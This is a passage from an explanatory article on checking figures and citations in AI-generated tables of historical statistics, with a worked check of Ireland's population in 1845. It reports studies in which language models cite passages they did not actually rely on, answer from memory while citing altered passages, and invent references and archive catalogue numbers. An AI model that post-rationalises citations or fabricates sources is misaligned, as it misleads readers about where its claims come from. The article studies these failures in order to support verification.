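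2. They added these words to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the sentence now cited the altered passage.

One question was who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

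A model might have cited the passage even without the added words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which it did. In the main test this rate was zero by design, because they chose only passages the sentence had not cited and used a setting at which the same input always produces the same answer.

Another version of the test shows why the control matters. The researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Answers cited this passage in every case without the added words, and in 79 to 90 per cent of cases with them. Without the control, a reader could wrongly conclude from the second figure that the words had a very large effect.

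The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved in the main test. The first three sets of questions use passages from Wikipedia, and the last uses other web pages.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

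On two of the Wikipedia sets, about one citation in seven moved. The rates were much lower for other web pages, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers caused the difference. The rate on one set of questions therefore does not reliably predict the rate on another.

Developers made Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search by training the same model further, rewarding correct answers regardless of the citations. None of the three cited statistically significantly more faithfully than the original model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. The test could have missed small changes, but it would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. The researchers also supplied the passages, although these models were trained to search for their own, so the results may differ in ordinary use.

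A moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan note that the altered passage does contain the added words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. In either case, the citation can depend on a few matching words instead of the meaning of the passage. In a table of statistics, the match might be a number, so the model could cite a document that gives 8.2 per cent for unemployment as the source for an inflation rate of 8.2 per cent.

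### Editing a retrieved passage

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where an answer came from by replacing the true value with a false one in every retrieved passage. In one case, they changed the passages to date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1037, from memory and cited two of the altered passages.

In another case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. This absurd answer shows that the model relied on the passages.

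The method works only if the researchers remove every trace of the true value. At first they edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. After they also edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the true value, the measured share of claims from memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Other experiments that replace values in this way could exaggerate the problem for the same reason.

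The result also depends on how far the false date is from the true one.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models answered from memory more often when the false date was further off. This can be sensible, since even a rough memory of when smartphones appeared is good reason to reject 1967. The smallest change most resembles a typical disagreement between statistical sources, and with that change the models followed the passages in over 90 per cent of the cases that the test could decide. The experiment was mostly about dates, so the rates might differ for other statistics.

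Answers from larger models sometimes point out such conflicts. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer contained the false value, the value learned in training and a warning that the passages might be wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never produced such answers. The warning is useful to someone checking a table, but they won't see it if they ask for only a number and a source.

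Abbas and colleagues also tried to find the post-rationalised citations with a program that estimates whether a passage supports a statement. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the claimed value after the edit. The program gave these citations a higher average support score (0.329) than citations for claims taken from the passages (0.214). Three similar programs did little better at telling the two groups apart. These programs are small and fairly old, and a leading language model might do better, but the results show that software can approve a citation because the passage is on the right subject, even when it gives a different number.

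### How often people misquote their sources

People also cite works that don't support their claims, so it would be unfair to judge models against perfect citation. Medicine has the best evidence on how often this happens. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with their cited sources. The studies covered about 32,000 claims and references. In 16.9 per cent of cases, the source did not properly support the claim.

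About half of these errors were major, meaning that they seriously misrepresented the source. One article claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but its sources did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors are usually small factual slips. For example, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

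The error rate has not fallen since the 1980s. Studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier version of the same analysis, gave a total of 25.4 per cent. The later figure is lower because it counts errors per claim rather than per reference, so it doesn't show that authors have become more careful. Many studies count the errors but report only how many references they checked, although an article may cite the same reference for several claims. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, argued for dividing by the number of claims instead. Authors cite each reference for an average of 1.56 claims, so 25 errors in 100 references is a rate of 25 per cent per reference but 16 per cent per claim. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated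 their older result per claim, it fell to 17.0 per cent.

The closest comparable figure for a model also comes from medicine. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* examined 3,250 references that GPT-4 gave in answers for patients. Of these, 383 were invented and 121 were real but did not effectively support the content. Together these make up 15.5 per cent of the references, close to the human rate of 16.9 per cent.

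But the two totals measure different things, because the human studies checked whether sources supported claims and did not measure how often authors invent sources. Only 4.2 per cent of GPT-4's real references failed to support the content, lower than the human rate of 8.0 per cent for major errors alone. GPT-4's task may have been easier, because many websites support general advice about scars, whereas a research article often cites one paper for one specific result.

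Other tests of models give much worse results. In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, fewer than half of the pages that GPT-5.4 linked to supported the claim, although the scoring was strict. Whether a model seems better or worse than human authors can therefore depend on the task and the scoring.

For historical statistics, the total human error rate is a better benchmark than the rate for major errors. Writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses may be a minor slip in a medical article, but it makes the figure wrong in a table of statistics. The total also includes *secondary quotations*, where the cited work repeats a claim from another source. Many studies count these as errors, at an average rate of 5.3 per cent. A fair comparison would exclude them, because the cited work could still pass the four tests for a verified source.

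The human error rates also come mostly from published articles, which co-authors, reviewers and editors may have corrected. A model's table is closer to a first draft. None of these studies compared how well people and models find sources for the same historical statistics, so they don't show which would make fewer mistakes. The human error rate is high enough that readers should also check important figures in published work.

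## Figures that a reader can neither confirm nor refute

Studies of misquotation start with a source that someone could open. A reader checking an old figure may be unable to open the source, or may read it and still not know whether the figure is right.

To refute a figure, a reader needs good evidence of a different number for the same quantity, place and date. An *undetermined figure* is one that a reasonable check has neither confirmed nor refuted. The term describes the state of the evidence, so a better search can change it. A reader can't conclude that such a figure is false because the check found nothing, or that it is true because nobody has found a mistake.

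### How many claims stay undetermined

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), an encyclopedia that language models wrote entirely from memory, gives some idea of how common this is. GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects that article linked to, and so on until there were about a million. Software split each article in a sample into up to ten short claims and fetched Wikipedia's page on the same subject. Another model then judged whether that page supported each claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough evidence.

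The table covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

| Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the first article | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Subjects further from the start are generally more obscure, and Wikipedia has less information on them. In the random sample, the share of false claims is between about 1 per cent, if every undetermined claim is true, and about 32 per cent, if every one is false.

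Saeed and Razniewski favor the low end and write that the model does not produce more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Their data can't establish this. Wikipedia will usually contradict a wrong birth date for a famous person. But if a model invents the number of pupils at a village school in 1890, the page on the village probably doesn't mention pupils, so the invented number gets the same verdict as the correct one would.

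Saeed and Razniewski (2026) are more cautious in *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper about the encyclopedia's website. They write that the undetermined claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible invention, and that the evidence is not enough to tell which. In one of their examples, an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undetermined. When the software used other websites instead, it found support for five of those six.

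### Sources that nobody can open for now

Historians use the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to study prisoners, refugees and relief work. The ICRC's *Digitization of archives* lists 27 series of files that are leaving the reading room so that an outside company can scan them. The files on relief for Russian refugees are due back in February 2027 and those on the Spanish Civil War in April. Only one of the 27 series has a copy on microfilm or microfiche. The scans won't go online immediately either, because the ICRC's website can't yet display them.

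Suppose a model cites the Spanish files for the number of prisoners delegates visited in 1937. The series is real and might well contain such a number, but no reader can check the figure until the files return.

A printed yearbook that nobody has scanned raises a similar problem, although here the obstacle is usually time or money. Another library may lend the volume, or a publisher may sell access to it. A reader may reasonably decide that one cell in a table isn't worth the trouble, but the number then remains unchecked. Online previews are of limited help because they may show the right digits without the heading needed to interpret them.

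### Works that a search does not find

A figure is even harder to check when the reader doesn't know whether the cited file exists. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers in its *Important notice* that chatbots asked for archive references may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two inventions, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository".

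The notice also gives innocent reasons why a search might fail. The citation may be incomplete, or another institution may hold the document. The committee does not promise to work out which explanation applies, and tells users that they may have to trace the history of the reference themselves.

Librarians face the same question about books and articles. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Sarah Falls, who runs its services for researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Many libraries list a printed book, so its absence from all their catalogues suggests that it doesn't exist. There is only one copy of a letter, and the archive's catalogue may describe only the box that contains it.

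The Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes a search that reached an answer. A researcher had asked for a 1970s journal article by a noted scholar of American legal history. The journal, issue and date were real. Two librarians checked the journal in print and online, then a database of articles, a worldwide library catalogue, old printed indexes and the notes in the author's other books. They found the article cited in only one place, a short post on a news website that appeared to be written by ChatGPT and listed three scholarly sources, only one of which was real.

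The citation named a specific issue, so they could check it and confirm that the article wasn't there. If the reference had been to "a letter in the state archives", they would not have known where to look.

Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the radio station WKAR that nobody can definitively prove that a work doesn't exist (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, 2026). Marcyk instead tells people where the article would be if it were real, and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be fairly sure that any citation referred to a real work, however hard it was to get.

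An example shows how much this change matters. Suppose librarians search for 1,000 works and never mistake an invented work for a real one.

| Real works among the 1,000 | Share of real works the search finds | Real but not found | Invented | Chance that a missing work is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 80% | 198 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 500 | 20% | 400 | 500 | 44% |

In the first row, nearly every work the librarians can't find is real, so they should keep looking. In the second, half the references are invented, roughly the share that *GhostCite* measured, so a work that the same search fails to find is more likely invented than real. The third row also assumes that half are invented, but the search is weaker, as it is for files that archives have catalogued poorly, so failing to find a work barely changes the odds that it was invented.

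### Citations to a whole database

A citation can also be too vague to refute. A reader can refute "Census of Ireland, 1845" by checking a list of Irish censuses and finding none for that year, but no reader will check every table and edition that "World Bank data" might refer to.

The Maddison Project has published several versions of its database of past incomes. According to GHDx, a catalogue of health data, the January 2013 update changed every figure for GDP per person before 1600 and many of those before 1820. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2020* (2020) notes that its method differs from that of the 2018 release. If a model cites only "Maddison Project" and its number doesn't match the newest release, the number may still come from an older one.

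Some estimates are in a project's publications but not in its database. Felice notes in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* that the Maddison Project's researchers mention an annual income of about $600 per person for ancient Mesopotamia but leave it out of the dataset. A reader who searched the database for Mesopotamia would find nothing and might wrongly suspect that the model had invented the figure.

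### When the record is itself an estimate

Even a precise citation to a freely available source may lead to a number that nobody measured. Maddison estimated GDP per person back to the year 1, long before any government calculated it. He gave his estimates in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries.

The economic historian Gregory Clark attacked Maddison's estimates in a 2009 review. In *A. Maddison*, a shorter version of the review, Clark calls the figures for the years before 1820 "fictions". He objects mainly to Maddison's assumption that the poorest societies lived on $400 a year per person. Of Maddison's 27 figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark found no explanation for the choice of $400. If Maddison had assumed $700, his figures would show no growth from the year 1 to 1820.

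Maddison was open about some of this. In *The World Economy* he states that he assumed an income of $400 for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1500, 1600 and 1700. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden he assumed that income per person grew by 0.17 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820. Over 320 years this means

income in 1500 = income in 1820 / 1.0017³²⁰ ≈ income in 1820 / 1.72

The Swedish figure for 1500 is therefore the figure for 1820 divided by 1.72. It contains no separate evidence about Sweden in 1500.

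Clark also argues that $400 is implausibly low. By his calculation, it would buy about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day and nothing else, while modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators typically eat about 2,340. He also calculates that if 40 per cent of people worked 300 days a year and wages made up 70 per cent of income, $400 would imply an unskilled wage of 1.55 kilograms of bread a day, compared with about 9 kilograms for English farm labourers in the 1440s.

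Persson (2008) defends the estimates in *The Malthus delusion*, a review of an earlier book by Clark. Persson praises Maddison's painstaking work to give long-run incomes an empirical basis, and objects that Clark rejects the estimates because they conflict with Clark's own theory, in which population growth kept people poor until about 200 years ago. Bolt and van Zanden (2014) report in *The Maddison Project* that later research led to different income levels for early modern western Europe but confirmed Maddison's levels for Asia. The 2023 release added estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

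Clark's criticism is most convincing for numbers that come straight from an assumption, such as the Australian $400. It is weaker for series that researchers have since rebuilt from wages, harvests and other records. A reader would need to know which kind of number a row contains, and the database may not make this clear. The project's researchers planned to mark four grades of reliability with colours, but *Maddison Project*, a page on the small economics wiki Devec Subwiki, reports that the colours were never added to the dataset.

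Population figures have the same weakness. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* examines a 1978 atlas that economists often use as a source. The atlas's population figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses.

When a row gives Australia's income in 1700 as $400 and cites Maddison, a reader can confirm that Maddison published this number. But no one has established whether people in Australia had that income, and library research is unlikely to settle the question.

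Some newer estimates come from statistical models. In *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025) estimate past incomes in Europe and North America from the birthplaces, deathplaces and occupations of about 563,000 famous people. Their method fills many gaps in the Maddison release they used, which covers only five European countries in the 1300s. When they tested the method on places with known estimates, its estimates were off by 22.6 per cent on average. They publish a range around each number, but a chatbot's table might give only the number. A reader who then found a figure 15 per cent higher elsewhere couldn't show that either was false.

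### How honest sources come to disagree

Two careful sources can give different figures because they describe different things. On Maddison's measure, Clark gives an income per person around 1820 of about $1,900 for England and $1,706 for the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, a poorer country. If a model writes "Britain, 1820, $1,900", a reader who looks up the United Kingdom will find a figure about 10 per cent lower and may wrongly conclude that the model's figure is mistaken.

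Database labels don't always show which territory a figure covers. Koch and colleagues point out that the Maddison Project's figures for Great Britain cover only England up to 1700, and that those for Italy cover only northern Italy up to 1861.

Sources may also measure living standards differently. Maddison put Italian income per person at $1,100 in 1500, 1600 and 1700, and $1,117 in 1820. Over roughly the same period, according to research that Clark cites, real wages in northern and central Italy fell by nearly half. Both could be right if people worked many more days a year to make up for lower pay. Some historians think this happened in England, although Clark sees very little direct evidence for it. A model could therefore cite a serious source whether or not it described Italians as becoming poorer.

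The least visible cause is the choice of prices. To compare incomes across countries, researchers pick a benchmark year, convert each country's income in that year into common dollars, and work backwards using the country's growth rates. Suppose a country's income grew tenfold between 1820 and the benchmark year. If researchers estimate its income in the benchmark year at $15,000, its income in 1820 was $1,500. If a revised price comparison raises that estimate to $18,000, the figure for 1820 rises to $1,800, even though there is no new evidence about 1820.

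Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested three ways of choosing benchmarks and kept 1990 prices as the basis for early incomes, with some adjustments. Other choices can change estimates of past incomes considerably. Francis (2022), in *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, concludes from a graph of competing estimates of British income relative to American income between 1770 and 1950 that no one knows much about past levels of GDP.

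A single number in a table may also come from more than one of these sources, since models can blend published versions. If the reader can't tell which territory, measure and prices a number uses, a mismatch with another source doesn't show whether the number is wrong.

### Invented references in published papers

A reader who can't find a source might take comfort from seeing it in a published paper. Two audits from 2026 suggest that this is becoming less safe. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. The audit had four steps:

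1. Software looked for each title in two large academic catalogues and matched 95.1 per cent of them.
2. A language model removed references to non-academic works and helped to correct badly extracted titles. This left 1.54 per cent unmatched.
3. The software looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. The researchers compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models became common, and treated the excess as invented.

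By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology, to 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December. They consider this total conservative because their software matched titles despite spelling mistakes and counted only titles that don't exist.

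This method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones. An unmatched reference might be a fabrication or an obscure real work, but obscure works had caused a steady rate of failed matches for years, so they don't explain a sudden rise. The estimate would be too high if failures to match real works had also become more common. It is also a poor guide to citations of censuses and yearbooks, because the second step would have removed many of them.

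In *Fabricated citations* (2026), Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and other colleagues instead tried to identify individual fabrications. Their software, as described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared its title with the one cited. If the titles didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title. It classed the reference as having a wrong identifier if any database contained the title, and as fabricated if none did. The system's precision was 91 per cent, so about one in ten of its positive results would be wrong.

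The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central. They appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and to one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues probably found fewer partly because they started from identifiers, so they would have missed any invented reference without one. They also applied several filters to avoid accusing real references, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess. Both groups found that the numbers rose sharply from the middle of 2024.

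Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Reports from publishers of statistics can also cite sources that do not exist. In March 2025 the World Bank published a report on obesity in South Asia. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* says that 14 of the report's 148 references to academic articles were to papers that do not exist. The checkers also looked at 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. The World Bank then withdrew the report for review.

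Retraction Watch was right to describe the academic articles and the policy documents differently. An academic article should be in a particular issue of a journal, so its absence from that issue is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. But a real policy document can disappear when a ministry redesigns its website, and historical statistics often come from policy documents. The people who wrote the report didn't explain how the references got into it, so outsiders don't know whether a language model wrote them.

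### Why a second match may confirm nothing

A reader who can't open the source may look for the same number elsewhere, but a match helps only if the second source obtained the number independently. A website that copies every number from a database will show the database's figure whether that figure is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1 and the match adds no evidence. Dozens of websites might repeat Gapminder's population for Slovenia in 1910, but all would depend on the same calculation.

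Checking a figure with a second model has a similar weakness. The three models in Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia all date the Association for Computational Linguistics to 1962. They may well have learned this from the same web pages, so the second and third answers add little evidence that the first is right.

A search could now find LLMpedia itself. Its article *World Bank World Development Indicators* gives a date and publisher for a real statistical database and describes the database's history. A notice at the top says that a model wrote everything without looking anything up. Someone who copies a sentence from the article into a report won't include the notice, and the next reader may take the report as confirmation. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a page on the site isn't even evidence that its subject exists.

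A fabricated reference can seem confirmed in the same way, because other papers repeat it. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the work have multiplied since 2024. Their audit accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so it would count a fabricated reference as real if enough authors had copied it. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that some of the fabricated references in the other audit have already spread to further papers and to systematic reviews that inform medical care. At the time of that audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

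Models also learn from published papers, so an invented reference cited in a paper could enter a later model's training data. That model might then give the same reference to a reader trying to check it.

### Who has to prove the figure

Topaz and colleagues write that every reference implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists and supports the claim. A model that wrote a reference from memory can't open the source afterward to back up that assertion, so the person who presents the table to others should do so. Libraries are starting to expect this. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose whether the sources came from AI, and to limit the time its staff spend on verification.

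Historians regularly cite files that few readers will ever see. Readers don't reject their work for that reason, because a historian has normally seen the file and can give the box number, describe the page or send a photograph. A model that has only written the reference from memory can't provide this evidence, even if its figure is true.

If the rule required readers to delete every undetermined figure, it would throw away good information, as it would have done with the five claims about the linguistics meeting. Readers can avoid this loss by keeping the figure and marking it as undetermined, as long as nobody uses it in a calculation or an argument that needs it to be right.

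An accusation of fabrication also needs evidence. The Virginia librarians had evidence because they had opened the issue in which the article should have appeared. A reader who has only searched a catalogue can report finding nothing, which leaves the figure unsupported but doesn't show that anyone invented it. Even a diligent reader can only call a number from the Red Cross files on the Spanish Civil War "undetermined" until the boxes come back.

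## How to check one figure against its cited source

The Red Cross files are an extreme case. Many older sources are in libraries or online, and a reader can check a figure against one of them in five steps:

1. Find the work in a catalogue.
2. Open the right edition.
3. Find the table.
4. Compare the quantity, unit, territory, date and vintage.
5. Write down the page and the result.

The guide *Verification & Citation* recommends a similar order for journal articles. It starts with the title, author, journal and page numbers, and ends by comparing the article's argument with the model's account of it. With statistics, most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, because a table can contain the number the model gave, but for a different year or territory.

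We can try the steps on the invented row about Ireland.

> Ireland, 1845, population 8.3 million, source: Census of Ireland, 1845

Checking is easier if you first decide which numbers would count as a match. The population in the row is rounded to 8.3 million, so any source figure from 8,250,000 to just under 8,350,000 matches.

### Finding the work

A list of all the Irish censuses is better evidence here than a failed catalogue search. According to the National Archives of Ireland's *Census records 1821-1891*, the government took a census every ten years between 1821 and 1911. The next census after 1841 was in 1851.

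A census in 1845 would also have left other traces. The National Archives of Ireland's *History of Irish census records* covers even the 1813 attempt, which the authorities abandoned after two years. The early censuses needed Acts of Parliament, and in 1841 police officers collected forms from households across the country.

The source in the row therefore doesn't exist, so its check ends here. But the citation can still help the reader look for a real source. The closest one is the 1841 census, so we apply the remaining steps to it, as if the model had only got the year wrong.

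### Opening the right edition

The year in a census report's title is often not the year of publication. Vision of Ireland, a website of historical statistics, lists one report from the 1841 census, published in 1843. Its reference is "1843 XXIV (504) 1", which means paper 504 in volume 24 of the parliamentary papers for 1843, starting on page 1. A reader who limits a catalogue search to works published in 1841 could miss this report.

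Some catalogues describe the report without providing it. One example is the record titled *Report of Commissioners on Census of Ireland, 1841 with appendix* in DIPPAM, an online archive about Irish migration. But Ireland's Central Statistics Office has scans, including the County Mayo pages in its *Census of Ireland for the Year 1841*.

A reader can still check whether a number is in the printed report of the 1841 census, even though nobody can count the household returns again. According to the National Archives of Ireland, most of the returns from 1821 to 1851 burned in Dublin in 1922, during the Civil War. By then the report with the totals had been in print for almost 80 years.

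### Finding the table

The DIPPAM record lists the county tables on pages 2 to 430 and the general summary tables on pages 432 to 440, so a reader looking for the national total can start with the summary tables.

Searching a scan for a number is less reliable than reading it, because software first has to turn the image into text and can misread digits. *Abstracts of the Census of Ireland taken in the Years 1841 and 1851*, on DIPPAM, is an official summary from June 1851 that compares the two censuses. In one place, its text version gives the 1851 total as "0,515,794" instead of 6,515,794. If a search finds nothing, the reader should check the image before concluding that the number isn't there.

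### Comparing the details

The summary of 1851 gives the population in 1841 as 8,175,124. The table compares this with the model's row.

| Detail | The model's row | The 1841 census | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Population | Population without the army serving in Ireland | Unclear |
| Unit | Millions of people | People | Yes, after rounding |
| Territory | Ireland | The whole island | Probably |
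| Date | 1845 | 6 June 1841 | No |
| Vintage | Not given | Total as printed in June 1851 | Unclear |
| Number | 8.3 million | 8,175,124 | No |

The 1841 census can't be the source for the row's 1845 figure, because it was taken four years earlier. Its count of 8,175,124 also rounds to 8.2 million, not 8.3 million. But the row could still be right, since the population would only have had to grow by 1.5 per cent in those four years to reach 8.3 million.

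The same name can refer to different territories. A modern database may use "Ireland" for the Republic, which leaves out six of the counties in the 1841 total. The same problem occurs within the census. The DIPPAM summary has one row for Cork with 773,398 people and another for the city of Cork with 80,720, and the population of the whole county is the sum of the two.

The date attached to a number can change when people repeat it. History Ireland's *The 1841 census*, a magazine article, reports that the census commissioners thought the population in 1841 should have been 9,018,799. Library Ireland's *Statistics on Ireland during the Famine Years*, an extract from a nineteenth-century book, gives the same number, but as the commissioners' estimate of what the population would have been in 1851 without the famine.

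According to the article, the number results from the population continuing to grow at the same rate after 1831. The population grew by 14.2 per cent between the 1821 and 1831 censuses, and another ten years at that rate would give about 8.87 million in 1841, not 9.02 million. This makes 1841 the less likely date, but a reader who wants to use the number should check the commissioners' report.

When a row gives an exact number, it matters which version of the source the number comes from. The summary of June 1851 warned that later revision might change its totals. Revision then raised the total for 1851 from 6,515,794 to 6,552,385, the number on the Vision of Britain website.

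Even the total for 1841 has two versions. The 1891 census report, as transcribed by Vision of Ireland, gives 8,175,124, but the 1861 report, also on Vision of Ireland, gives 8,174,031. The difference of 1,093 people looks more like a correction than a misprint because it is spread across all four provinces, with 850 in Leinster. PastPlace's *Total Population*, a modern database page, uses the lower number and lists the 1861 report as its source. Someone who copies that number and cites the 1841 census has an official number with the wrong source. The difference doesn't matter to a reader who needs only "8.2 million".

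### Recording the result

The reader should write down enough for someone else to repeat the check. This includes the edition, the page, the figure as printed and any note about what the figure covers. *Verification & Citation* also recommends keeping the date of the conversation, the name of the model and the prompt.

A check should record separately whether the source contains the figure and whether the figure itself is confirmed, refuted or undetermined.

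For the Irish row, the note at this stage might be "Ireland had no census in 1845. The 1841 census counted 8,175,124 people on 6 June. The 1845 figure is not yet determined."

### Looking for the figure elsewhere

The number may still be correct even if the reference is bad, so the reader now looks for Ireland's population in 1845 in other sources. Nobody counted the population that year. Historians can't calculate it exactly from births and deaths either, because Ireland did not begin general registration of them until 1864. *Ireland's Great Famine*, an article on the economic history website EH.net, calls the famine's death toll of one million "an informed guess" for the same reason. Any population figure for 1845 is therefore an estimate, and the reader needs to know who made it and how.

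There are at least three:

| Source | Population in 1845 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Official yearly estimates | 8,295,061 | Not explained |
| An almanack for 1855 | 8,344,142 | Growth at the rate of 1831 to 1841 |
| A journal article from 1986 | 8,525,000 at the end of the year | Year-by-year reconstruction |

The first number takes some arithmetic. In April 1914 a member of parliament asked how Ireland's population had changed in the years around 1846. The government's answer, in Hansard's *Ireland population*, part of the record of parliamentary debates, gives the estimated increase for each year but no totals. History Ireland gives a total of 8,199,853 for 1841, apparently from a yearly series by the education commissioners. Adding the increases for 1842 to 1845 gives

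8,199,853 + 21,073 + 18,906 + 36,795 + 18,434 = 8,295,061

This assumes that the total and the increases belong to the same series. The article's estimate for 1846 is 8,287,848, which is close enough to make the assumption plausible.

The second number comes from Eddie's Extracts' *Extracts from M'Comb's Presbyterian Almanack for 1855*, a transcription. The almanack has a population for every year, although there was a census only every tenth year. We can reproduce its number for 1845 from the counts of 1831 and 1841:

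8,175,124 × (8,175,124 / 7,767,401)^(4/10) ≈ 8,344,000

The almanack's number therefore shows only what the population would have been if growth had continued at the same rate after 1841.

The third estimate is from Boyle and Ó Gráda (1986), *Fertility trends, excess mortality, and the Great Irish Famine*. They reconstructed the population for each year from 1821 to 1851 and concluded that it reached an all-time peak of 8,525,000 at the end of 1845. Catalogue records of this paper contain small errors of the kind that models also make. The website Zendy misspells the second author's name as "Ó Grádo", and University College Dublin's repository lists the names in reverse order. A reader who searched for the exact wording of one record might not find the other.

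The first two estimates round to 8.3 million, but they don't count as two independent confirmations. One is a projection from the census, and the other may be too, since the answer in parliament did not explain the method. Boyle and Ó Gráda's estimate is nearly 3 per cent higher than the figure in the row.

The estimate of 8,525,000 people in Ireland at the end of 1845 also depends on assumptions, especially about how many people left for Britain. If the 1841 census was complete, the estimate implies growth of about 0.9 per cent a year after it, compared with 0.5 per cent between the 1831 and 1841 censuses. Either growth sped up or the 1841 census missed people. History Ireland reports that an official in County Clare found a third more people in one district than the census had recorded, but one district is little evidence about the whole country.

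The same reconstruction gives 7,847,000 for 1831, 1 per cent above that year's census. This supports the method only weakly, because historians had doubted the 1831 count. The National Archives of Ireland explains that the census enumerators believed the government would pay them according to how many people they recorded.

It therefore remains unclear whether the figure of 8.3 million is correct. The sources that agree with it are a projection and a series with no stated method, which are not enough to confirm it. The higher estimate is better evidence, but it rests on uncertain assumptions and is for a different date in 1845, so it is too weak to refute the figure.

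### The corrected row

The reader can replace the undetermined figure with one whose author, date and method are known.

> Ireland (whole island), end of 1845, population about 8,525,000, estimate from a year-by-year reconstruction, source: Boyle and Ó Gráda, *Demography* 23(4), 1986, pp. 543–562, figure in the abstract

This row has a verified source, because the paper contains the number for the same place and date. The word "estimate" matters as much as the reference, because without it readers would assume the figure was a count. Someone who needs a count can change the year to 1841 and use 8,175,124.

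### Software that checks references

Checking one row took a dozen sources, but software can do part of the first step. SourceVerify, the checker in the study by Smith and colleagues, looks for a match to a reference's details in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and DOI registries. Four people also judged 288 of the references, some twice, giving 301 ratings to compare with the software's results.

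| SourceVerify's result | Ratings | Real works, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 75 | 75 |
| Verified with an error | 61 | 61 |
| Needs a human | 66 | 14 |
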